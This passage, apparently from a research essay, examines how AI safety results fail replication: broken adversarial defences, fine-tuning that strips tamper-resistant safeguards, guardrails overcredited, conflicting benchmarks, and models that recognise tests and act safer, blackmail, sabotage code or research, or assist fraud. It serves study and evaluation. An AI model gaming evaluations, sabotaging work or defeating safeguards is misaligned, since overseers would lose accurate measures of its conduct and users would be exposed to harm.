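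Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using. The remedies often eliminate misalignment in ordinary conversation and can lower it under cues, so a developer who claims only this much has good evidence. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) later improved on them. It took the 5% of training examples that were free of the bad behaviour, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. It inoculated the rest. In all six set-ups, the bad behaviour appeared less often under prompts that had not asked for it, including kinds of prompt left out of training.

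*Conditional misalignment* shares four of its five authors with the original study, so in the educational experiment they were correcting their own work. One of them, Daniel Tan, had led a paper that proposed inoculation prompting. OpenAI researchers had proposed both uses of benign data. The team found faults both in remedies its own members had worked on and in those proposed by others.

### Why an outsider could miss the trigger

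In Anthropic's honeypot experiments, the gain appeared close to the training data and disappeared further away, whereas here it appears far from the bad data and shrinks close to it. Dubiński and colleagues chose their cues knowing the training data, and they doubt that anyone without that knowledge would guess them. An independent laboratory that built a completely new environment, with no fish and no Python, would probably have confirmed all of these gains without testing the claim severely.

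The obvious remedy is to let outside testers see the training data, or at least a description of its worst parts. Access to the model's internals may also help. Kwon and colleagues compared prompts by the internal state each produced in the model just before it answered. The closer this state was to the average during inoculated training, the more bad behaviour the prompt tended to bring back. In the smaller of their two models, the rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording and meaning. A tester could use this measure to choose which prompts to try first, although the evidence is only correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

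### Thirteen out of thirteen

A remedy for emergent misalignment is supposed to lower the rate of misaligned behaviour, so one trigger that still works doesn't refute it. Claims about defences against attackers are usually stronger, because an attacker will search for conditions that make the defence fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a critic needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

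Outsiders have re-tested image recognition defences against adversarial examples for years. An adversarial example is an image changed in ways that a person would hardly notice but that cause a computer to mislabel it. Researchers measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of images that the computer still labels correctly under attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 that were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system but had no mathematical proof. Seven of them interfered with the gradient, the information about how small changes in an image affect the system's errors. Standard attacks rely on the gradient, so they failed even though misleading images, known as adversarial examples, still existed. The defences' developers had taken this failure as evidence of a strong defence. Using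 attacks that allowed for the interference, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training, which trains the system on adversarial examples, was not among the seven, and the re-test did not contradict its developers' claims.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences in 2017 were tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but that nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they attacked, in most cases to that of a model without the defence. The teams behind twelve of the defences replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

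The thirteen papers had mostly used adaptive attacks, as recommended, but had not taken them far enough. They commonly reused an attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. This is a good argument for outside testers, because people who have just built a defence may find it hard to try hard to break it. It also casts doubt on any replication requirement that a developer could meet by running a standard list of attacks.

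*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traces the apparent robustness of Sabre, a defence accepted at a major security conference, to a programming error. The Sabre paper reported that the best attacks succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence. After Carlini corrected one line of the evaluation code, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

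A careful reader could have spotted the problem from the paper alone. On one dataset, Sabre was more accurate under attack than without any attack. It also reportedly kept about 93% accuracy against changes large enough to turn any picture solid grey, which is impossible. A second laboratory that only reran the original code would probably have reproduced the error along with the result.

Sabre's developers responded with three revised versions, some with components that the paper had not described, and Carlini defeated each one. This resembles the shrinking claims that Nosek and Errington describe, except that the defence kept changing instead of the claim. Unless the developers commit to one version, each failed re-test applies only to the latest version tested.

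### Safeguards that should survive tampering

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so anybody can download these open-weight models and train them further. A little fine-tuning is often enough to undo a model's safety training, so researchers have looked for safeguards that survive it. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) presented one called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and reported that attackers could not remove it even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. RepNoise's developers reported that a model with this safeguard still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

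In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two safeguards, including RepNoise. For RepNoise, they kept the released model, code, data and scoring, and changed only the order of the training examples, which they randomized. In two of the three original training settings, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. When they removed the randomness, they reproduced the published figure. A direct replication would therefore have succeeded even though the broader claim, that RepNoise protects a model against harmful training, was wrong.

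Qi and colleagues found the same with TAR, which is meant to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of a model. The test uses multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives 25% accuracy. For three attacks, the original paper reported accuracy near that level under two and about 45% under the third. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the highest accuracy exceeded 60% for all three, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. Each published figure fell within the range of the five runs.

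Both papers can have reported their measurements correctly. If each run of an attack has a 30% chance of success, a researcher who runs it once has a 70% chance of reporting that the safeguard held, while an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). The average over runs is the right figure for an accidental loss of safety, but the worst case matters against a deliberate attacker. The TAR paper's main result was an average over 28 attacks. For the biology safeguard, 20 of these were variations of the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset.

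Other small changes also had large effects. The safeguards did worse when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a widely used one. An early version of TAR scored near 25% in the standard question format, but over 45% when they asked the questions in a chat format and someone read the full answers. The next version fixed this but overreacted to harmless biology questions. Both safeguards also largely failed after fine-tuning on material that contained none of the information they were supposed to have removed, from which Qi and colleagues infer that the information had stayed in the model.

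The two groups cooperated to some extent. Tamirisa and colleagues thank several of the re-testers for useful discussions, and Qi and colleagues used the newer version of TAR for most of their tests at its authors' request. Qi and colleagues think the safeguards may still make misuse harder, but recommend narrower claims about them. Their example is the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

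A safeguard's rating should state how long it is expected to hold. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen safeguards and tested six of them against an attacker who keeps training the model. They applied each of the six to four open models and attacked every protected model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. A model judge scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by 0.37 on average.

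That count overstates the failures, since a safeguard could weaken a little and still be useful. A better comparison is with an unprotected model after the same training. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the unprotected model finished with a harmfulness score of 0.528 and the six protected ones scored between 0.515 and 0.527, so the safeguards reduced the score by at most 0.013. One safeguard, VAA, did hold on Zephyr, whose score never exceeded 0.069, but it had cut the model's accuracy on general tests from 66% to 43% before any attack. In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but also much less capable, which is a partial success for the defender.

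Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so they could not measure the variation between runs that Qi and colleagues had found. One of the six safeguards was built to remove knowledge about biological weapons, but they adapted it to resist harmful requests in general, so its failure is weaker evidence against the original. The pattern is still convincing because the results moved in the same direction across four quite different models and all six safeguards.

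### How much of the credit belongs to the guardrail

Other defences leave the model unchanged. A guardrail is a separate program, often another language model, that reads each request and can block it before the main model answers. Testers usually count how often the whole system refuses, which mixes the guardrail's blocks with the main model's refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately. If the guardrail blocks G requests and the main model refuses M of those it receives, the guardrail's share of the system's refusals is G / (G + M).

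They sent 100 harmful requests at a time through one text guardrail to two main models, and varied only what the guardrail could read.

| Text available to the guardrail | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the main model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
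| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last condition, in which the defence receives the plain version of a disguised request, can't occur in real use because an attacker wouldn't supply that version. A tester could easily create it by mistake, though, because a widely used benchmark stores both versions side by side and the code that Zhang and colleagues started from had a single field for the request. This mistake made the guardrail look three to six times as effective as it was. It seemed to cut successful attacks by 38 to 59 percentage points compared with the unguarded model, when the real reduction was 9 to 20 points.

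The error was even larger for ECSO, a defence in which the model checks its own answer and may write a new one. Its largest measured benefit, a 63-point fall in successful attacks, shrank to a statistically insignificant 3 points when ECSO could read only what the attacker had sent. Zhang and colleagues had registered a prediction that the checking step would account for the difference, but that step contributed nothing. The difference came from the step that wrote the new answer, which had been answering the plain request instead of the disguised one, so the test no longer contained the attack.

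One defence, SemanticSmooth, passed the re-test. It paraphrases each request several times and takes a majority vote. It cut the success rate of one type of attack from 57% to 2%, regardless of which text its internal judge received. This result makes the others more credible because it shows that the re-test did not fail every defence.

The study has limits. A system can be perfectly safe even if its guardrail gets a small share of the credit, because the main model may refuse on its own. Zhang and colleagues also examined the code of four other test systems and of the benchmark. They found ways for the same mistake to happen, but no other published figure that it had distorted, so the study has only one clear case.

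### Which claims get re-tested

Anyone who read only these studies might conclude that most published mitigations are worthless. That would be a mistake, because re-testers tend to pick targets they expect to fail. Suppose that a fraction f of all published mitigations would fail a re-test, and that researchers re-test a fraction s₁ of those and a fraction s₀ of the sound ones. The failure rate among re-tested mitigations is then

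f × s₁ / (f × s₁ + (1 − f) × s₀).

If 30% of the mitigations in a hypothetical field are unsound, and researchers re-test 40% of these but only 5% of the sound ones, then 77% of the re-tested mitigations are unsound (0.12 / 0.155). The re-tests make the field look mostly broken even though most of its mitigations are sound. Researchers may also leave a re-test unpublished if it confirms the original claim, because it makes a less striking paper.

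The re-testers here chose their targets in quite different ways:

| Re-test | Choice of targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Every defence of one type at one conference | 7 of 9 failed at least partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | One defence for each idea, from three conferences | 13 of 13 weakened |
| Qi and colleagues | Two safeguards with clearly stated claims | Both failed |
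| Zloczower and colleagues | Six of fifteen safeguards, to cover different mechanisms | All weakened, though one held on one model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three defences that use the request at different points | Two benefits overstated, one confirmed |

Only Athalye and colleagues examined a complete set, so 7 in 9 is a real failure rate, but only for one kind of image defence in one year. Tramèr and colleagues report every defence they initially selected, so they did not drop any that held up. But they chose each of the thirteen to illustrate a distinct idea, which makes the set more varied than a random sample.

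Qi and colleagues picked RepNoise and TAR because their developers had said exactly what the safeguards should withstand and what would count as failure. This puts careful developers at a disadvantage, since vaguer claims would have been harder to refute and might never have been re-tested. The re-tests also come from a small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini is an author of both image-defence studies, the Sabre critique, and the re-test of RepNoise and TAR, so those results partly reflect one researcher's skill and choice of problems. Estimating how often safety claims fail in general would require drawing mitigations at random from a defined list and publishing every result.

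## How far safety benchmarks agree with one another

A gain can also vanish in a second environment because the two environments give conflicting results even for models that nobody has retrained. If one test ranks model A as safer than model B and another ranks B as safer than A, the tests measure different things or at least one of them measures badly. Either problem could also make them give different results for an intervention. This is one form of the Duhem–Quine problem, and researchers can find out how serious it is by running the same unchanged models through several benchmarks.

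### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues sorted safety tests along six axes, catalogued 40 benchmarks for AI agents, and ran twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out a user's harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in data. ODCV-Bench, which two of the researchers helped build, gives the agent a performance target and counts how often it breaks ethical or legal constraints to reach it. The table shows unsafe scores for six of the models, where higher is worse.

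| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 scored worst of all the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on ODCV-Bench but tied for worst on AgentDojo.

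To summarise the disagreement, the researchers used Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m benchmarks each rank n models from safest to least safe. Add up each model's ranks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. As ProofWiki's *Kendall's Coefficient of Concordance* gives the formula,

W = 12S / [m²n(n² − 1)].

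Here is a small example with three tests and four models:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so S = 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35, and W = 420/540 = 0.78. If test 3 ranked the models in the order D, C, B, A instead, the totals would be 6, 8, 7 and 9, S would fall to 5, and W would fall to 0.11. Tests 1 and 2 would agree as closely as before, so two benchmarks can agree even when W is low.

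Unrelated rankings do not usually give a W of 0. That requires every model to have the same total, which happens only if the rankings cancel out exactly. If r is the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, then

W = [1 + (m − 1)r] / m.

For unrelated rankings, r is 0 on average, so W averages 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues found a W of 0.10, which corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2. The p-value was 0.94, so unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement about 94% of the time.

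### What the low agreement leaves open

The researchers conclude that there is no evidence that the benchmarks agree, which is a weaker claim than that they disagree. They calculated W for only the eleven models with complete results. With so few models, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed an average correlation of 0.2. Noise also hides agreement. On AgentHarm, with 50 tasks per model, a score of 4% has a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 13%, and a score of 12% has one of 6% to 24%, so the order of many of the models could be due to chance.

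InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to the ranking because ten of the eleven models scored zero. According to R Documentation's *Kendall's coefficient of concordance W*, users should correct W for ties like these. The rounded published scores give a W of about 0.15 before this correction and 0.19 after it. Both are above the reported 0.10 but below 0.25, so the conclusion doesn't change.

Much of the disagreement is unsurprising, because the benchmarks test different risks. A model could refuse every criminal request and still follow malicious instructions in an email. Li, Fung and colleagues also compared AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency, and found rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.92 among the four with enough data. Tests of the same risk can therefore agree closely when they share a design and scoring method.

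The results for prompt injection are harder to explain. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the hidden instructions in essentially every AgentDojo case but in none of the InjecAgent cases. Li, Fung and colleagues think highly capable models follow all the instructions they read, and they cite the agreement between workplaces as support. But such models should also have obeyed the hidden instructions in InjecAgent. The workplaces would also agree if a scoring fault affected all of them.

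The direction of AgentDojo's scores matters because W, the measure of agreement among the benchmarks, depends heavily on it. If those scores were reversed and the other three benchmarks stayed the same, W would be about 0.56 after correcting for ties, which is statistically significant agreement. Nothing in the paper shows that the scores are wrong, but a few transcripts would be enough to check. The released files include score summaries but not the full logs, so an outsider would have to rerun some cases.

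InjecAgent would also be a poor second environment for most of these models because they already score zero on it. It did show a large gain for the small models in Chen and colleagues' study, so whether a benchmark can detect an improvement also depends on the model.

A developer can't be sure of getting an independent test by picking another benchmark from the catalogue. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simple sandboxes, and only five use live systems or realistic software containers. Two benchmarks picked at random would both be sandboxed about 72% of the time. If they agreed, it might be because they differ from real use in the same ways.

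### The same models under different conditions

Gringras examined disagreement more directly by giving the same models largely the same questions in different ways. The main experiment, which followed a registered and later amended plan, produced 60,112 scored responses from six models. It used four benchmarks: BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, a combined set testing whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and a set of questions about sycophancy.

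Each model answered under four configurations. One was a direct call with no scaffold. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could reason and use simple tools before answering. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, which the first copy could then revise. The map-reduce scaffold split each question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls, and combined the answers.

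Benchmark choice explained 15.1% of the variation in whether a response counted as safe, while the scaffold explained only 0.5%. Much of that 15.1% reflects how hard the benchmarks are. With direct calls, models gave the safe answer to 91% of BBQ questions but only 34% of sycophancy questions. Benchmarks that differ in difficulty can still rank models in the same order, so the 15.1% is not a measure of how much they disagree.

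The interaction between model and benchmark is a better indication of disagreement. It is the variation that arises because a model does better, compared with other models, on some benchmarks than on others. It accounted for 1.9% of the variation, slightly more than the 1.5% that came from consistent differences between models, so which model looked safer depended about as much on the benchmark as on the model. Most of the remaining variation was between individual responses from the same model on the same benchmark under the same scaffold.

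The scaffold's 0.5% is misleading in the other direction, because large effects cancelled out. These are the average changes from a direct call, in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning safer:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Refusal set | −5 | 0 | +7 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| All four | −1 | −1 | −7 |

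The multi-agent scaffold's average effect across all four benchmarks was small enough to pass a formal test of equivalence to a direct call, with a margin of two points. On BBQ alone, the scaffold scored eight points lower than a direct call.

Even the zero for map-reduce on sycophancy combines large changes in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of resisting sycophancy fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% in direct responses to 32.2% under map-reduce. Llama 4's rose 18.8 points on the same questions, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to about 2, although neither had been retrained.

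Part of map-reduce's effect on the other benchmarks came from missing answer options. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually didn't pass the options to the calls that worked on the parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models but none in Llama 4, so missing options can't be the whole explanation. The new instructions also told the model to consider the options, and that may have helped by itself.

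### Question format

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions in five models.

| Subject | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

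On the three safety subjects, changing the question format shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points, as much as many safety interventions do. It also changed the ranking of models. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version, scoring 57% to Claude Opus 4.6's 42%, but Claude Opus 4.6 led 75% to 60% in the open-ended version.

Every model scored at least 97.5% on the open-ended bias questions, which left almost no room for improvement. If training had reduced bias on the multiple-choice questions, a replicator who switched to the open-ended format would have reported a failure because of this ceiling.

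The differences do not isolate the effect of format, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judge scored the open-ended ones. An earlier post on the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, argued that a lenient judge was an unlikely explanation, because leniency should also have raised the scores on the two factual subjects. The current paper is more cautious. The judge used different instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient about sycophancy and strict about facts. The test of facts about AI had only ten questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so this control can't rule out an effect as large as most of those in the table.

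### Scoring rules

Scoring the refusal set required a judgement about whether the model had really refused. Gringras compared a model judge with a cruder keyword rule and found that the choice between them would have changed four of five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek's score on one measure fell by 14.2 points under the keyword rule but rose by 3.6 under the judge. In another analysis, the share of cases counted as leaking harmful information during intermediate steps was 39.3% under the keyword rule and 4.4% under the judge. The fifth finding, about excessive refusal, stayed much the same, at −15.3 points by one method and −13.7 by the other.

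The judge could also be wrong, but a second judge from another company gave the same verdict on about 95% of the responses compared. The results are therefore unlikely to depend much on one judge's quirks, although both judges could make some of the same errors.

Simple bugs can have effects just as large. In a side experiment, a program that extracted answers mistook the word "I" for the letter of a multiple-choice option. Two commercial agent frameworks appeared to differ by 48 points until Gringras fixed the bug, which reduced the gap to 15. The earlier post also describes an exercise in which government testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how they had extracted the answers and the limits they had set on output length. A second laboratory should therefore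 check that it can reproduce the untreated model's original score in the original environment before it reports that a gain has disappeared.

### Whether one safety score is reliable

Companies and regulators might prefer a single safety score that averages over benchmarks and scaffolds. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be with a generalizability coefficient, G. Let V be the variance between models that would remain whichever benchmarks and scaffolds the tester chose, and let E be the variance that depends on that choice. Then

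G = V / (V + E).

A G close to 1 means that a model with a better average would probably also do better on other benchmarks of the same general kind, while a G close to 0 means that the models' ranking mostly reflects which tests the evaluator happened to use. The estimate was 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance in the models' averages was stable. Gringras projected that tripling the number of benchmarks to twelve and doubling the number of scaffolds to eight would raise G to only about 0.51.

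However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. At the bottom of this range, the average does not measure any general property of a model, and at the top it measures one very well. The interval is so wide mainly because the estimate rests on only five models, after Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro, which lacked sycophancy results. Small changes to the analysis also moved the estimate a lot. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini 3 Pro.

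The earlier post reported a G of 0.000 and concluded that no combined score had any reliability. Gringras later found that 2,000 sycophancy responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed them. The estimate is still 0.00 when those and some other faulty records are included. The reported effect of format on BBQ also shrank from 16.2 points to 4.8 between the two versions. The data give no good reason to trust a combined score, but they don't show that one would be useless.

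### From disagreement about models to disagreement about gains

Neither study measured a model before and after a safety intervention, so neither shows directly how often two environments disagree about a gain. A simple formula helps to connect the two questions. Split the rate at which model M misbehaves in environment E into three parts:

r(M, E) = a(E) + b(M) + c(M, E).

Here a(E) is how much misbehaviour the environment provokes in general, b(M) is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and c(M, E) is whatever is peculiar to that model in that environment. For an original model M₀ and a retrained model M₁, the gain is

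g(E) = [b(M₀) − b(M₁)] + [c(M₀, E) − c(M₁, E)].

The term a(E) has cancelled out, so one environment can be far harsher than another and still show the same gain. The large share of variation that Gringras attributes to benchmark choice is therefore not in itself a problem for replication. The peculiar effects in c do not cancel this way. If training only teaches the model to leave spreadsheets alone, c improves in the office but b stays the same.

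M₀ and M₁ share nearly all of their training, so they probably have more of these peculiarities in common than models from different companies do. Rankings of unrelated models may therefore overstate how often environments would give conflicting results for an intervention. To find out, researchers would have to test several interventions in several environments and compare the gains. The formula is also approximate, because rates can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

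### Controls for both environments

A replication should begin by stating the construct, the behaviour that both environments are supposed to measure. "Prompt injection" is too vague, as AgentDojo and InjecAgent show. "Changes figures in a record to make a missed target appear met" is specific enough for a reader to judge whether a second test measures the same thing. The replicators can then deliberately change the subject, the tools or the question format, and say which they changed.

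Researchers should test the untreated model in both environments, along with a positive control (an intervention already known to reduce the behaviour) and a negative control, such as the extra training on recipes. If the positive control has no effect in the second environment, that environment probably can't detect improvements, and a new intervention's failure there is little evidence against it.

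A positive control should be about as strong as the gain the test is meant to detect. A test that can detect when a model starts refusing every task could still miss a moderate improvement. For some kinds of misbehaviour, no known intervention works reliably, so testers could instead compare an ordinary model with one deliberately trained to misbehave. This at least shows whether the environment can distinguish between them. Both environments also need some harmless tasks, to catch excessive refusal. Of the 40 benchmarks in Li, Fung and colleagues' catalogue, 24 measure only safety.

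Suppose the office team from the earlier examples has trained its model to keep honest records. Outside laboratories build an insurance test, in which the assistant can backdate claims to meet a deadline, and a school test, in which it can alter attendance figures. The positive control is a short instruction in the prompt never to change a record. Each version of the model goes through each test 400 times, with these invented rates of falsification:

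| Version of the model | Office | Insurance | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 12% | 40% | 3% |
| Trained on recipes | 12% | 39% | 3% |
| Given the instruction | 4% | 15% | 3% |
| Trained for honesty | 2% | 30% | 3% |

Compared with baseline, honesty training lowered the rate of falsified records by 10 points in insurance (95% confidence interval about 3 to 17 points), the same as in the office, and did not change it in the school. Someone who looked only at the trained model's raw scores would think that the training had worked in the school and failed badly in insurance, where the trained model still falsifies more records than the untreated one did in the office.

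However, the school result is weak evidence against the training, because the instruction changed nothing there either. The instruction had removed about two-thirds of the falsification in the other two tests, so it should have lowered the school's rate to about 1%. The school's judge may be wrongly flagging 3% of honest runs, in which case no intervention could lower the score. The laboratory should read the flagged transcripts before it reports a failed replication.

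The insurance test can detect improvements, since the prompt instruction lowered the falsification rate there by 25 points. In the office test, the honesty training lowered the rate by 10 points and the instruction by 8, but in the insurance test the training lowered it much less than the instruction did. The team could fairly claim that its training reduces falsification in both settings, but not that it works better than adding a sentence to the prompt.

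The training reduced falsification by the same number of percentage points in both settings, but it removed five-sixths of the falsification in the office and only a quarter in insurance. The percentage-point fall measures how many false records the training prevents per hundred runs, while the proportional fall is often a fairer comparison when the baselines are this far apart. The laboratories should choose one measure before they run the tests, or they will be able to report whichever makes the replication look better.

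## Tests that models recognise, and evidence from real use

The controls in the insurance and school tests would not expose a model that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose the honesty training taught the office assistant to keep accurate records only during tests it recognises. The trained model would then falsify less in those tests, whoever built them. Each laboratory would report a successful replication even though the model still falsified records in real use.

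Let q be the share of runs that the model treats as a test, r_T its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r_R its rate in the others. The measured rate is

q × r_T + (1 − q) × r_R.

Suppose both rates start at 12%, and training lowers r_T to 0% but does not change r_R. The measured rate then falls to 1.2% in tests where q is 0.9, but only to 11.4% in real use, where q might be 0.05.

More environments barely help if the training may have taught the model to recognise tests. Four passes on the 80/20 hospital test raised even odds to 256 to 1 when the training either worked or was useless. With a 50% chance that the training works, a 40% chance that it is useless and a 10% chance that it teaches the model to recognise tests, four passes raise the odds that it works to only 4.9 to 1. This assumes that test-recognising models also pass 80% of the time. No number of passes can raise the odds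 above 5 to 1, because honest models and test-recognising models pass equally often.

### Recognising one scenario and recognising tests in general

A model may recognise a particular scenario because its training data described it. Anthropic's story of Kyle and his affair is public, so a model trained on recent web text may have learned how it is supposed to end. Someone building a new environment can fix this by writing a different story. But a model may also recognise that a scenario is a test from features that many tests share, such as very high stakes, a convenient chance to misbehave, or tool output that looks invented, and a new story may well have all of these.

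A published prompt can also distort results in ways that are hard to predict. Researchers rewrote an insider-trading scenario from 2024 in 200 ways, keeping the meaning but varying the length, and ran each version 100 times on several models. Llama 3 went along with the illegal trade in over 85% of runs with the published wording, but in about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in no runs with much shorter versions and in about 30% with slightly shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run.

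Training a model on material similar to a test can make it look safer than it is, as Anthropic's honeypot experiments showed, but here the published wording made two models look worse. The cause is unknown, though prompt length probably matters, since an older Llama model also did worse on longer prompts. The experiment did not establish that the models had seen the scenario in training. Still, an intervention that fixed only Llama 3's reaction to this wording could show a gain of more than 80 points and make almost no difference to users.

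*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the earlier blackmail tests with new case studies and found frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A laboratory that only reran the blackmail scenario would not have looked for either behaviour, which is a good reason to write fresh scenarios for a replication.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

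Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave 17 open models 313 forbidden requests disguised as role-play. In one condition the system prompt did not mention a test. In another it included a notice that the model was undergoing a formal evaluation, with an explanation of the theme, the scoring and the possible consequences. A second model read the reasoning and judged whether the model being tested had recognised a test.

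| Model | Safe answers, no mention of a test | Recognised a test | Safe answers, told of the test | Recognised a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 3% | 100% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 0% | 78% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 6% | 34% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 0% | 12% | 8% |

A developer who told only the retrained model about the test could report a large gain without changing anything else. But these figures don't isolate the effect of recognising a test, because a model that reads how the testers will score it may take that as an instruction to refuse.

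In other conditions, the rate of safe answers did not closely follow the rate of test recognition. When DeepSeek-R1 had its five most recent test exchanges in memory, it recognised a test 92% of the time but gave safe answers only 7% of the time. With the same kind of memory, Mistral Large recognised the test 97% of the time and gave safe answers 92% of the time. When the researchers added a false assurance that this was not a test, recognition fell to 6% but safe answers fell only to 72%, so most of the extra caution did not depend on the model mentioning a test. The earlier refusals in its memory may have been enough to prompt more.

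Fan and colleagues do not assume that a model which behaves better in tests is trying to deceive anyone. It may have learned to do this from text about people, such as students who guess what an examiner wants. The motive makes little difference to a replication, because in either case the score overstates how well the model behaves in real use.

### An environment that resembles real work

If models recognise tests because the tests are clumsily designed, better design should reduce recognition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried this on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, in which each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research.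 For instance, the model might have to write training data that would make its successor less inclined to preserve itself.

Souly and colleagues started from Petri, but its auditing model, on its own, often supplied suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake tool output. They therefore recorded the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends to its model in normal use, and built a scaffold with the same tools and a detailed system prompt.

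To check its realism, they collected transcripts of their own institute's work with Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks through the scaffold. They then showed the Claude models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

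In the same scaffold, the models could still reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real transcripts when asked, often because the work was so sensitive. Souly and colleagues distinguish environment-driven awareness, which comes from things like fake tool output, from task-driven awareness, which comes from the task itself. For these models, their scaffold mostly removed environment-driven awareness but not task-driven awareness. A test based on ordinary office work would be easier to disguise than one that offers a chance to sabotage an AI company.

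Task-driven awareness does not invalidate a test if the model would be just as suspicious when the same task came up in real work. The relevant quantity in the formula above is the difference between q in the test and q in real use. That difference may grow as models do more of this research for real and have less reason to think such a task must be a test.

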